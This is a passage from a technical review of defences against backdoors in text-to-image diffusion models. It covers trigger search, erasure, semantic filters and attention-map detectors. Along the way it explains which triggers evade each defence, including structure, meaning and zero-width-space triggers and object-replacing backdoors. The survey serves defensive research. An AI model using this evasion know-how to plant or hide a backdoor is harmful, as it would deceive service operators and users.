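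EmbGA could give a reviewer a readable guess at a backdoor's unknown target, but someone first has to pick a prompt that activates the backdoor. Zheng and Fang's test was also easier than real use, because they got their images by openly asking the image generator Midjourney for the hidden content, not from a backdoored model.

### Finding the trigger inside a flagged prompt

Once a detector has flagged a prompt, the search shrinks from the whole vocabulary to a few dozen tokens. Wang and colleagues use a halving procedure for this in T2IShield, after a separate detector has picked out the suspicious prompts:

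1. Generate an image from the full prompt.
2. Generate an image from the first half of the prompt and compare the two. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, continue with the first half.
3. Otherwise, do the same with the second half.
4. If neither half passes, treat the flag as a false alarm. If one does, split it again, and stop when a single token remains.

Suppose the trigger is "latte", the target is a portrait of a man in a hat, and the prompt is "an old latte boat on a quiet lake". The full prompt produces the portrait, and so does its first half, "an old latte boat". "An old" does not, but "latte boat" does, and so does "latte" alone. This search takes four new images. A search takes at most six for a prompt of eight tokens and at most twelve for one of 64.

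Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. It worked best, with an F1 score of 86.4%, when they measured image similarity with CLIP and set the threshold at 0.85. It took about 39 seconds per prompt, nearly three times as long as generating one image. They consider this too slow to run on every prompt, so they use it only on flagged ones.

Halving the prompt assumes that the trigger determines the whole image regardless of the other words, which Zhai and colleagues call trigger dominance. This assumption holds for a backdoor that always returns the same portrait. But if the backdoor only adds a small patch, half the prompt produces a different scene with the same patch. The similarity may then fall below 0.85, and the procedure can dismiss a correct flag as a false alarm.

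It also assumes that one half contains the entire trigger. If the trigger is "beautiful cat" and the prompt is "there is a beautiful cat on the sofa", the halves are "there is a beautiful" and "cat on the sofa". If the backdoor requires both words, neither half activates it, neither image resembles the original, and the procedure again clears a triggered prompt. When the phrase comes earlier, as in "a beautiful cat is sitting on the sofa", the first half contains the whole trigger, but the next cut separates the two words.

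Stopping the search at two tokens instead of one would help only sometimes. Two adjacent words can occupy seven positions in an eight-token prompt, and a cut separates them in three of those positions. The operator would also have to know the trigger's length in advance. The search works even less well when the trigger is a situation, because "an old man feeds pigeons in the park" splits into "an old man feeds" and "pigeons in the park", and neither half describes the whole situation.

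Replacing one word at a time avoids cutting the prompt into parts. In their work on diffusion dynamics, Li and colleagues swap each word of a flagged prompt for several words with little meaning and measure how far the prompt's suspicion score falls. They take the median fall for each word so that one unlucky substitute doesn't decide the result. If a trigger needs both "beautiful" and "cat", replacing either one disables it, so the test should identify both. The method requires several new runs for every word in the prompt.

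Li and colleagues compared their method, NDDL, with T2IShield and with NaviT2I, the later version of Zhai and colleagues' NaviDet. The table gives the share of triggered prompts in which each method identified every token of the trigger.

| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
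| Sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

T2IShield's scores for longer triggers are hard to explain, because the halving search that Wang and colleagues describe stops at one token and so can't return a whole sentence. Li and colleagues may have adapted the search. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than T2IShield's exact scores. All three methods had the most trouble with sentence triggers.

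### Erasing a trigger from the model

An operator who knows the trigger can try to remove its effect from the model's weights instead of adding the trigger to a list. Wang and colleagues tested two existing methods for editing what a model associates with a word, using each to try to make the trigger behave like an empty prompt. ReFACT edits the text encoder, and UCE edits the cross-attention layers.

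The test covered 16 triggers with 100 prompts each. The attack success rate was 97% before the repair, 1% after ReFACT and 20% after UCE. Wang and colleagues also used CLIP to compare the model's images with images from the same prompts without the trigger. The average similarity was 0.52 before the repair, 0.85 after ReFACT and 0.53 after UCE. UCE blocked most of the attacks but damaged the pictures, so users would still not get what they asked for. ReFACT took 63 seconds per trigger and UCE took five, but the difference matters little because the operator makes the repair only once.

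UCE stopped the attack completely for all eight look-alike letters but failed completely for "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko", two of which are ordinary words. Wang and colleagues suspect that UCE struggles because triggers are usually meaningless tokens, which are hard to locate in cross-attention, but this explanation fits their results poorly. The location of the backdoor may matter more than the meaning of the trigger, because all three failures came from the attack on the UNet, while the look-alikes came from the attack on the text encoder.

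Erasing an ordinary word such as "coffee" probably has the same drawback as deleting it from prompts. The similarity score would not show this, because the reference images come from prompts without the word.

The 1% figure applies only to triggers the operator has already found. Other repair methods also require a known trigger. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025), for example, assumes that the defender knows the trigger phrase.

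### What "enumeration-based" means

T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I check incoming prompts and do not search a vocabulary for triggers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, nevertheless cite all three as examples of defences that find trigger strings by enumerating candidate tokens and probing the model. T2IShield's detectors analyse the attention maps that a prompt produces, UFID alters the prompt and compares the resulting images, and NaviT2I masks the prompt's tokens one at a time, of which there are at most 75 in Stable Diffusion.

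A vocabulary scan such as TokenScanner can expose a backdoor before anyone has used its trigger, but it tests tokens one by one in fixed templates. A detector for incoming prompts can work only once a triggered prompt arrives, but that prompt contains the complete trigger, however long it is. A vocabulary scan might therefore still find a backdoor that evades the detectors T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I.

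## Why a list of strings cannot cover a meaning

Suppose the operator knows that the trigger is a situation: an old man feeding pigeons in a park. To put it on a trigger list, the operator has to write out the prompts that describe it. The subject could be "an old man", "an elderly man", "a grandfather" or "a pensioner". These four wordings, with five for the action, three for the birds, four for the place and four sentence orders, combine into 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 960 descriptions.

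Users also add details. Suppose a prompt can include a modifier for the light, one for the season and one for the man's clothes, with ten choices each. The user can also leave any modifier out, so each has 11 possibilities and the total rises to 960 × 11³ = 1,277,760. A filter can ignore details at the end of a prompt, but a detail in the middle, as in "an old man in a red coat feeding pigeons", splits the stored phrase.

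At 80 characters each, these strings take up only about 100 megabytes. The operator could also store just the building blocks (16 phrases, four sentence orders and 30 modifiers) and have the filter match any combination of them. The list fails because it misses wordings that nobody thought of. If the phrases for subject, action, object and place each cover 90% of what users write, and the gaps are independent, the combinations cover only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the prompts. About a third of the triggered prompts get through, and unexpected sentence orders would let more through.

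In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) counted wordings for real sentences to find a fairer way to score machine translation. Their annotators took 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences averaging 24 words, typed in equivalent English wordings for short phrases, and combined these into longer ones. Each sentence took two to two and a half hours. A single annotator produced a median of 1.5 million English versions of an Arabic sentence and 5.2 million of a Chinese one. Combining all the annotators' phrases raised the medians to 210 billion and 850 billion.

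Some of those versions are ungrammatical, and most image prompts are shorter than 24 words and so have fewer versions. But even these enormous sets left out ordinary sentences. Dreyer and Marcu compared them with translations that other people had written independently. Turning one of these translations into the nearest version in the set took edits amounting to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were minor, such as an optional "the", a different spelling, or "this" in place of "that", but any one of these differences makes a filter that requires an exact match fail.

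### Why different wordings can activate the same backdoor

The UNet computes its keys and values from the text encoder's vectors, not from the user's string. Let T(y) be the encoder's output for a prompt y, T(y′) its output for a paraphrase y′, and W the matrix for the keys or the values in one layer. Then

$$\lVert W\,T(y)-W\,T(y')\rVert=\lVert W\,(T(y)-T(y'))\rVert\le\lVert W\rVert\cdot\lVert T(y)-T(y')\rVert$$

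The double bars around a difference denote its size, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. If W can at most double a vector's length and the encoder outputs for the two prompts differ by 0.1, their keys or values differ by at most 0.2. Prompts with similar encoder outputs therefore have fairly similar keys and values in cross-attention, even if they share no words. The inequality holds for every matrix, including one in a backdoored model. If one of the two prompts produces the target, the other has a good chance of producing it too.

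This is a reason to expect paraphrases to work, but it does not prove that they will. The inequality covers a single multiplication, and the softmax, many further layers and the remaining denoising steps come after it. Any of these can magnify a small difference. If the matrix has a large norm, the limit is also too loose to be useful. And because the inequality sets only an upper limit, and W can shrink differences as well as stretch them, a prompt far from a known trigger may still get similar keys and so is not guaranteed to be safe.

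The argument also assumes that the encoder puts paraphrases close together. This often fails for the full output because T(y) is a table with one row per token, and the subtraction compares the tables row by row. One extra word at the start of a prompt moves every later word down a row, so the tables can differ a lot even when the prompts mean the same thing. Zhai and colleagues use the same distance in NaviT2I to measure how much masking one token changes a prompt, but masking leaves the other words in the same rows.

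The inequality is more informative about the single vector for the first end marker, which depends on the whole sentence. This vector strongly affects the image. In *Relation Rectification in Diffusion Model*, Wu, Yang and Wang (2024) masked parts of the encoder's output in Stable Diffusion. Masking the end marker destroyed much of the image's content, while masking the vectors of individual words made only marginal changes.

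Evidence on how close paraphrases lie in CLIP is mixed. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) found that prompts closer together in CLIP tend to produce more similar images, as the argument requires. This relationship was stronger for distance in CLIP than for distance in a general-purpose sentence-similarity model.

Rewording a prompt can move its vector some distance. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 video-search queries through seven CLIP-type models, reworded the queries, and checked whether the models still ranked the same images at the top. After a synonym or a paraphrase, the top results overlapped very little. Typing errors and punctuation changes altered the results less. Rankings are sensitive to small shifts, because the models had about a million video frames to choose from and a small shift can reorder frames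 with nearly equal scores. But Tran and Rossetto also measured how far the vectors moved, and found that much of the effect of paraphrases came from larger movements.

Paraphrases of one scene are therefore better pictured as a loose cluster than as a single point. Some of them may not trigger a backdoor attached to the scene, but many that no one has written down can.

### What breaks each kind of trigger

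Two kinds of trigger have no fixed words. A structure trigger is a grammatical pattern, and a meaning trigger is a situation that the prompt describes. The table compares them with string triggers and shows what should happen to each when someone rewords the prompt.

| Trigger | Example | Synonyms for its words | Different sentence order | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | "beautiful cat" | usually breaks it | leaves it intact if the phrase stays together | usually breaks it |
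| Structure | a clause with "when", followed by the main clause | leave it intact | breaks it | usually breaks it |
| Meaning | an old man feeding pigeons in a park | leave it intact | leaves it intact | leaves it intact |

The entries follow from the definitions, but real backdoors don't always match them. A string trigger may also be activated by closely related words, as when "fashionable" activates a backdoor on "fashion". An unusual paraphrase may fail to activate a meaning trigger. The new sentence order must also preserve who does what, since "pigeons feeding an old man" describes a different situation.

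For the structure trigger in the table, "When the rain stops, a girl opens the window" and "When the shop closes, a boy rides home" are both triggered prompts, though they share only "when", "the" and "a". No useful list entry covers both, because "when" would also match prompts that use it in other positions, such as "A girl opens the window when the rain stops". That prompt has the same words and meaning as the first but lacks the pattern, so the backdoor should stay inactive. Rewriting prompts before generation is therefore worthwhile, because it can remove the pattern and keep the meaning.

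An operator who knows the pattern could also store the pattern itself and check each prompt with a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical parts of a sentence. This check might block few ordinary users' prompts, since Zhai and colleagues note that the sentence patterns used as triggers in research on text models seldom occur in image captions. Structure triggers are therefore a bigger problem for lists of strings than for filtering in general.

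Triggers without fixed words came from research on text classifiers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a study of language models, traces triggers based on structure and on writing style to papers from 2021. For a while it was unclear whether either kind would work in an image model. In 2025, Zhai and colleagues looked for weaknesses in their own detector, NaviT2I, by trying a backdoor meant to activate when the prompt read like the Bible.

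The biblical-style trigger worked poorly. Its attack success rate was 28.5%, and the target also appeared for 16.3% of clean prompts. A one-token trigger in the same comparison succeeded 97.8% of the time and never produced its target for a clean prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 on a busy service had a biblical style. Among 100,000 prompts, the backdoor would produce its target for about 28 of the 100 biblical prompts and more than 16,000 of the others, so users would quickly notice that something was wrong. Zhai and colleagues did not count the style trigger as a successful attack and gave no detection score for it.

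They suspected that the UNet takes in text through a mechanism too simple to pick up such features. The text encoder is another plausible explanation. A dog described in biblical prose looks like any other dog, so encoding the style strongly would do little to help CLIP match pictures to captions, which is what it was trained to do. A prompt in that style and its plain version may therefore get similar vectors. A backdoor trained on one would then tend to fire on the other as well, which fits the high rate of accidental firing.

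If this explanation is right, the failure of a style trigger does not mean that meaning triggers will also fail, because CLIP did learn to record what a scene contains. Later work supports this. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) demonstrated a structure trigger in a text-to-image model. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chen and colleagues reported a backdoor that responds reliably to a meaning in diverse wordings and strongly resists current input-level defences.

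### Storing meanings instead of strings

A filter could compare meanings instead of wording. The operator would store the vector of a known trigger, compute the vector of each incoming prompt, and block the prompt if the two were within a set distance. Researchers have built such filters to block requests for unsafe images.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, presented an early example. The operator supplies a list of forbidden concepts, such as "murder". The text encoder converts the concept and the prompt into vectors, and a small additional network weighs the prompt's tokens by their relevance to the concept. In "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should fall on the last word. The network then produces one vector for the concept, $h_c$, and one for the prompt as seen in the light of that concept, $h_{p,c}$. Latent Guard blocks the prompt if

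$$\min_{c}\;D_{\cos}(h_c,\,h_{p,c})<\gamma$$

where γ is the threshold and the minimum runs over all the concepts on the list. The cosine distance, $D_{\cos}$, is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles.

To train the network, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about 578 harmful concepts and a harmless version of each prompt, such as "a man gets kissed" for "a man gets murdered". Training pulled the vector of each concept towards its harmful prompt and pushed it away from the harmless version and from unrelated prompts. In one test, the harmful prompts contained the listed concept itself, and in another they contained a synonym. Half of the test prompts were harmless, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

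| Method | Accuracy with the listed concept | Accuracy with a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% |
| Plain CLIP distance | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Language model without a list | 74.7% | 76.4% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% |

Synonyms made the word list almost useless, but they also defeated a filter that only measured distances in CLIP. On the synonym test, the plain distance had an AUROC of 58.7%, against 91.4% for Latent Guard. Both start from the same encoder, so its vectors must contain useful information that the plain distance misses. Most of Latent Guard's advantage depended on the harmless twins. When Liu and colleagues left them out of training, its AUROC fell to 60.7%.

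The test may understate how well plain distance works, because it compared the name of a concept with a whole sentence and used harmless prompts designed to be near misses. An operator who has caught a triggered prompt can compare one sentence with another, and most clean prompts on a real service have nothing to do with the trigger. Plain distance might do considerably better under those conditions, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

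Latent Guard has two features that would suit a trigger filter. The operator can add a concept without retraining the network, and on 145 concepts absent from training, its AUROC with synonyms was still 91.3%. It is also fast, taking about 35 milliseconds at most to check a prompt against 3,000 concepts.

A newer filter, *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025), uses the text vectors differently. It passes the vector of the end marker to a small classifier that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. It covers seven categories, including violence, self-harm and illegal activities, and at most 5.48% of attempts to get around it succeeded. *SafeGuider* also edits unsafe prompts so that users get a harmless picture instead of a refusal. Such editing would be harder with a meaning trigger, because an edit that preserves the scene the user asked for also preserves the trigger.

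*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) compares a prompt with sets of harmless and harmful concepts instead of with one concept at a time. For a trigger filter, the harmless set could hold near misses, such as an old man photographing pigeons. *InGuard* (2026) classifies prompts from the text vectors of five newer image models and also checks the image partway through generation. Its labels cover pornography, gore and intellectual property. The image check could stop a backdoor whose target falls into one of those categories, whatever the trigger was, but not one whose target is an ordinary object.

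Latent Guard uses the image model's own text encoder, which is sensible when the model is trustworthy and the danger comes from the user. But a backdoor can sit in that encoder and make its vectors for triggered prompts unreliable, so a filter adapted to detect backdoor triggers should use a clean copy of the encoder from another source.

### Different meanings with similar vectors

A filter based on distance also inherits CLIP's errors, and one of the worst is failing to clearly distinguish who does what to whom. "A dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" contain the same words. Wu and colleagues found that pairs of prompts with the two participants swapped had almost identical end-marker vectors, with a cosine similarity close to 1. As a result, Stable Diffusion frequently draws a bowl on a book when asked for a book on a bowl.

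*DisCoCLIP* (2025) tested the same weakness with captions such as "A woman holds a puppy" and "A puppy holds a woman". CLIP matched pictures to the right caption about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own text encoder, designed to account for grammar, reached 94%. According to Tran and Rossetto's review of earlier work, CLIP is also unreliable with negation and counting, so it may represent a park without pigeons much like a park full of them.

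This makes it hard to choose a distance threshold. Suppose the paraphrase "a pensioner scattering crumbs for birds on the green" is at a distance of 0.25 from the stored trigger, and the reversed scene "pigeons feeding an old man in the park" is at 0.02. Any threshold that catches the paraphrase also blocks the reversed scene, and probably many other prompts in between.

How much of this a better filter could fix depends on whether the encoder discards the difference or only makes it hard to find. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this for attributes such as colour. When CLIP had to match a picture to either "orange square and blue triangle" or the same caption with the colours swapped, its accuracy was 50% to 56% on three datasets, barely better than chance. But a simple linear classifier could identify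 a given object's attribute from the text vector alone with 99% to 100% accuracy. This shows that the vector contained the information and that CLIP's comparison between text and image did not use it.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how much of a signal survives in CLIP's vector for a whole sentence and found 98% for colour but only 52% for spatial relations. A wider encoder didn't help. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tested ten CLIP-type encoders on left versus right. Plain similarity scored 0.517, close to chance, while a separate method of reading the same vectors averaged 0.874. But that method was given the objects to look for. When a parser had to extract the objects and their relation from the sentence, the average dropped to 0.628.

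A trained filter could therefore separate some reversed scenes that a plain distance confuses, but probably not all of them. The confusion may do less harm than it seems, because the backdoor receives much the same vectors as the filter. If the encoder gives two prompts nearly identical vectors, a backdoor on one may well fire on the other, and blocking both would be right. However, the UNet receives the whole table of vectors, while a filter that reads only the end marker misses differences in the other rows.

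An operator who can describe the trigger could also ask a language model whether a prompt describes an old man feeding pigeons, instead of relying on CLIP's distances. In tests by Liu and colleagues, synonyms did not lower the language model's accuracy, even though the model was small by current standards and had to judge whether prompts were unsafe in general, which is a vaguer task than recognising one described scene. Liu and colleagues objected that the model was slow, at 0.383 seconds per prompt. But Zhai and colleagues measured more than seven seconds for a check that runs all 50 denoising steps, so a language model would add little to the time a user already waits for a picture.

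### Innocent and unknown triggers

Even with better matching, the trigger may be an innocent scene. A filter that correctly recognises the old man and his pigeons blocks a picture the operator would be happy to provide, just as a list with "coffee" on it does, whereas a filter that correctly recognises gore blocks something the operator has already decided to forbid. An operator with a second model from an unrelated source could send the matching prompts to that model instead.

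Harmless prompts that resemble the trigger can also cause false alarms. Latent Guard's accuracy of 82.8% with synonyms means that its false-alarm rate and its rate of missed prompts add up to about 34%. If it flagged 5% of the harmless prompts, it would miss 29% of the harmful ones. On a service with 100,000 prompts a day, it would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower for a filter with one stored trigger, because Latent Guard compared every prompt with 578 concepts, and each comparison could produce a false match.

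Like a trigger list, all these filters depend on someone specifying what to look for. Liu and colleagues showed this by shortening Latent Guard's list of concepts and testing the filter on a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts. Its accuracy was 79.4% with all the concepts, 60.0% with half of them, and 54.8% with a tenth, which is barely better than guessing. The developers of a safety filter can list most of what they want to block, because people broadly agree on which kinds of pictures are violent or pornographic. Nobody can do the same for backdoors, since an attacker could choose any situation as the trigger.

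A search for unknown triggers defined by meaning also has no fixed vocabulary to test. Combining 1,000 subjects, 500 actions and 1,000 objects gives 500 million situations, even without places. At Wang and colleagues' speed of 14 seconds per image, testing each situation once would take one graphics card 222 years, or 1,000 cards about 81 days. The search would still miss any trigger that depended on a place or on a word outside those lists.

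The trigger is easier to identify once someone has caught a triggered prompt and recognised the target in its picture, because the operator can then change one element of the scene at a time. If the target still appears when the park becomes a street, the place is not part of the trigger, but if it disappears when the man photographs the pigeons instead of feeding them, the action is part of it. Testing five alternatives for each of the four elements requires 20 images, which take less than five minutes at the same speed, though several elements may need a second try because the pictures vary from one run to the next. These tests produce a description that a filter can store, but the first triggered prompt has to come from a user's complaint or from a detector that works without knowing the trigger.

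## Detecting triggers from the model's attention maps

A detector can look for a trigger's effects inside the model without a stored list of trigger strings. The cross-attention layers are an obvious place to start because the prompt enters the UNet through them. T2IShield compares the attention maps of a prompt's tokens with one another. A later method from the same group tracks how the maps change between denoising steps, and GrainPS examines the keys and values that the model computes from the text. Each method relies on the trigger leaving a particular trace, which some backdoors don't leave.

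### Maps that all look alike

With a clean prompt, each word's attention map tends to show where the thing named by that word appears in the picture, so the maps differ. Wang and colleagues noticed that the maps hardly differ with many triggered prompts. When a trigger such as "latte" makes the model draw a fixed picture, the other words' maps take on much the same structure as the trigger's. Wang and colleagues call this the "Assimilation Phenomenon" and argue that a trigger can force specific content into the image only by suppressing the other words.

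T2IShield's first detector, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation, measures how far the maps are from their average:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\sum_{x,y}\left(M^{(i)}_{x,y}-\bar{M}_{x,y}\right)^2}$$

Here L is the number of tokens, $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token i averaged over the 50 denoising steps, and $\bar{M}$ is the mean of all the maps. For each token, the detector squares the difference between the token's map and the mean map in every cell, adds up the squares and takes the square root. F is the average of these distances. A low F means the maps are alike, and the detector flags a prompt if F is below 2.5.

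Suppose a prompt has three tokens and each map has four cells in a two-by-two grid. The table shows one clean prompt and two versions in which "latte" is a trigger. The weights in each cell add up to less than 1 because the start and end markers receive the rest.

| Prompt | Map of "sky" | Map of the middle word | Map of "lake" | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sky over lake", clean | 0.5, 0.5 / 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 / 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 / 0.5, 0.5 | 0.27 |
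| "sky latte lake", similar shape and strength | 0.35, 0.15 / 0.25, 0.05 | 0.3, 0.1 / 0.3, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.05 / 0.35, 0.15 | 0.07 |
| "sky latte lake", same shape, different strength | 0.15, 0.05 / 0.15, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.15 / 0.45, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.1 / 0.3, 0.1 | 0.15 |

For the clean prompt, the mean map is 0.3 in every cell. The map of "sky" differs from it by 0.2 in all four cells, so its distance from the mean is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4. The map of "lake" is also at distance 0.4, and the map of "over" equals the mean, so F = (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.27. In the second row the maps are nearly identical, and F falls to a quarter of that.

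The third row shows a weakness of the measure. All three maps have exactly the same shape, with the left side three times as strong as the right, but "latte" gets three times as much attention as "sky". F is twice as high as in the second row, even though the shapes now match. In real backdoors, Wang and colleagues saw that look-alike letters made the maps similar in both shape and strength, whereas word triggers made them similar mainly in shape.

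F also depends on the size of the maps. If every cell differed by the same amount, F would be eight times as high for a 16 by 16 map as for a 2 by 2 map. The threshold of 2.5 therefore suits only the set-up for which Wang and colleagues chose it.

### Comparing how the maps vary

The second detector, Covariance Discriminant Analysis, keeps more information than a single distance. It first writes out each map as a long list of numbers and shortens the list to 20 numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the maps vary most. Let $s_i$ be the shortened list for token i and $\bar{s}$ the average over all tokens. The detector then computes the covariance matrix C, whose entry for the a-th and b-th of the 20 numbers is

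$$C_{ab}=\frac{\sum_{i}(s_{i,a}-\bar{s}_a)\,(s_{i,b}-\bar{s}_b)}{L-1}$$

C is a 20 by 20 table, however long the prompt is. Its diagonal shows how much each of the 20 numbers varies from token to token, and the other entries show which of them rise and fall together.

Covariance matrices are awkward to classify directly, because subtracting one from another can give a matrix that isn't a possible covariance. The detector therefore takes the matrix logarithm. It splits C into directions and the variance along each, replaces every variance with its logarithm, and puts the matrix back together. Variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 are then evenly spaced, and ordinary straight-line geometry works. (A prompt of eight tokens has at most seven variances above zero, and zero has no logarithm, so an implementation needs a workaround such as adding a small constant.)

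The last step is linear discriminant analysis. It uses labelled examples to find the line along which triggered and clean prompts lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. A new prompt's position on that line determines its label. Unlike the first detector, which needs only a threshold, this one needs triggered prompts for training. An operator facing an unknown backdoor has no prompts known to trigger it, so the examples have to come from other models with known backdoors.

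Wang and colleagues tuned the detectors on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts, using eight triggers. They then tested the detectors on the same number of new prompts, with eight other triggers and different targets. The clean prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by real users. Half of the triggers were look-alike letters, used for backdoors in the text encoder. The others were words such as "kitty" and "mignneko", used for backdoors in the UNet.

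The first detector reached an average F1 score of 86.5% and the second 88.9%, but scores differed greatly between the two kinds of trigger. The last column of the table gives the false-alarm rate calculated from the other figures, assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts for each kind, as there were overall.

| Detector | Trigger | Detection rate | Share of flags that were correct | F1 score | Implied false-alarm rate |
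|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (distance) | letters | 97.8% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 8% |
| First (distance) | words | 95.8% | 66.1% | 78.0% | 49% |
| Second (covariance) | letters | 85.8% | 96.6% | 90.8% | 3% |
| Second (covariance) | words | 95.0% | 80.2% | 86.9% | 23% |

The first detector caught word triggers almost as often as letter triggers. It did worse on word triggers almost entirely because it raised more false alarms, although Wang and colleagues conclude that word triggers are more deceptive. Since the detector used the same threshold for both, clean prompts must have scored lower in the models with word triggers. This may be because the word backdoors, unlike the letter backdoors, altered the UNet, which computes the attention maps, and so made the maps of clean prompts more alike as well.

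These false-alarm rates would be a serious problem in practice. Even the second detector would wrongly flag almost a quarter of the clean prompts sent to a model with a word trigger. T2IShield's halving search could clear some of the false alarms, but checking each one takes 39 seconds.

An operator can reduce false alarms by running clean prompts through the suspect model and choosing a stricter threshold. A further test by Wang and colleagues gives an idea of how many more triggers this would miss. When they set the first detector's threshold using letter triggers alone, it caught 71% of the prompts with word triggers instead of 95.8%, and the implied false-alarm rate fell from 49% to 11%. The F1 score barely changed, from 78.0% to 77.5%, although the two settings would perform very differently in practice. The second detector transferred less well in the other direction, catching only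 67.6% of the letter triggers after training on word triggers alone.

Both detectors take about a hundredth of a second per prompt once the attention maps are ready. But the maps are averages over all 50 denoising steps, so neither detector can flag a prompt until the model has already done the computation for the image. The operator can still withhold the image from the user.

T2IShield relies on trigger dominance, the assumption that the trigger determines the whole image. The trigger's wording matters less, so T2IShield could in principle detect a trigger with no fixed words if that trigger makes the words' attention maps alike. A backdoor that changes only one object breaks the assumption. For example, if "beautiful cat" produces a zebra but the rest of the prompt still produces people walking in the background, the other words must keep their own maps, so the detectors flag nothing unusual.

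### Following attention from step to step

Averaging attention maps over 50 steps discards the order in which they change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use that order in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, focusing on the end marker, whose vector summarises the whole prompt. They argue that with a clean prompt, attention soon moves from this summary to the individual words that matter, so the end marker's map changes faster than the average map. With a triggered prompt, it changes more slowly because the model is following a fixed pattern.

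The simpler variant, DAA-I, treats each token's map separately. It measures the change in a map between two steps by the same kind of distance that T2IShield uses, and then subtracts the average change of the other tokens from that of the end marker:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{j=t}^{t+s}\left[\Delta I_L^{\,j}-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\Delta I_i^{\,j}\right],\qquad \Delta I_i^{\,j}=\lVert M_i^{\,j+1}-M_i^{\,j}\rVert$$

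For each of a few early steps, DAA-I takes the change in the attention map of the end marker, token L, and subtracts the average change in the other tokens' maps. The prompt's score is the sum of these differences. If the end marker's map changes by 0.10 and the others by 0.06 on average, that step adds 0.04 to the score. If the end marker's map changes by only 0.03, the step subtracts 0.03. Most clean prompts scored above zero and most triggered ones below it. DAA-I flags a prompt if its score is 0.00048 or less.

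The second variant, DAA-S, allows for the fact that the maps influence each other. It represents each token by a single number, its state $x_i$, and lets the states develop according to an equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\gamma_i x_i+c\sum_{j}W_{ij}(x_j-x_i)$$

The first term shrinks each state towards zero, since every $\gamma_i$ is negative. The second pulls it towards the states of other tokens, more strongly when their maps are similar ($W_{ij}$ close to 1) and not at all for the least similar pair ($W_{ij}=0$). The constant c sets the strength of this pull. DAA-S solves the equation numerically and compares the end marker with the other tokens as before, using their states instead of their maps. Wang and colleagues prove that the states always settle down, but only a test can show whether the scores separate triggered prompts from clean ones.

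They tested both variants on five kinds of backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with six models of each kind. They used four models of each kind to choose the steps and thresholds, and the other two, which had different triggers, for testing. They made a clean counterpart for each triggered prompt by removing its trigger. They left out triggered prompts that failed to produce the target, which is fair because a detector does no harm by missing them.

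| Trigger | What the backdoor changes | F1, DAA-I | F1, DAA-S | AUROC, DAA-I | AUROC, DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | whole picture | 95.7% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Word | whole picture | 95.2% | 96.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Sentence structure | whole picture | 56.7% | 66.7% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| Phrase | one object | 75.3% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| Zero-width space before a noun | one object | 50.0% | 60.5% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
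| Average | | 74.6% | 79.5% | 86.2% | 87.7% |

The structure trigger is the most interesting case because no list of strings could cover it. DAA-S ranked these prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 97.5%, but its F1 score was only 66.7% because the threshold was in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues' results with a different setting also support this explanation. When they raised c from 1 to 5, the F1 score for structure triggers rose to 80.3%, while the AUROC barely moved.

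T2IShield's first detector had an even wider gap between AUROC and F1 score in this test. For structure triggers, its AUROC was 94.1% but its F1 score was 0.7%, so it missed nearly all of them at a threshold of 2.5. But Li and colleagues, in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, measured an AUROC of only 40.9% for that detector and 78.3% for DAA-S, so it is still uncertain how well attention maps reveal structure triggers.

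A better threshold would not help much with the zero-width space, because an AUROC of 61% is close to guessing. On a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, flagging every prompt would give an F1 score of 67%, which is higher than either variant's. This trigger is the one attention analysis handles worst, but it is also the easiest to remove with simple text clean-up.

Both weak results involve backdoors that replace one object and leave the rest of the scene as the prompt describes it. Dynamic Attention Analysis assumes that a trigger makes attention move away from the end marker more slowly. When most of the picture still follows the user's words, attention can move much as it does with a clean prompt. The method therefore still relies on a weaker form of T2IShield's assumption.

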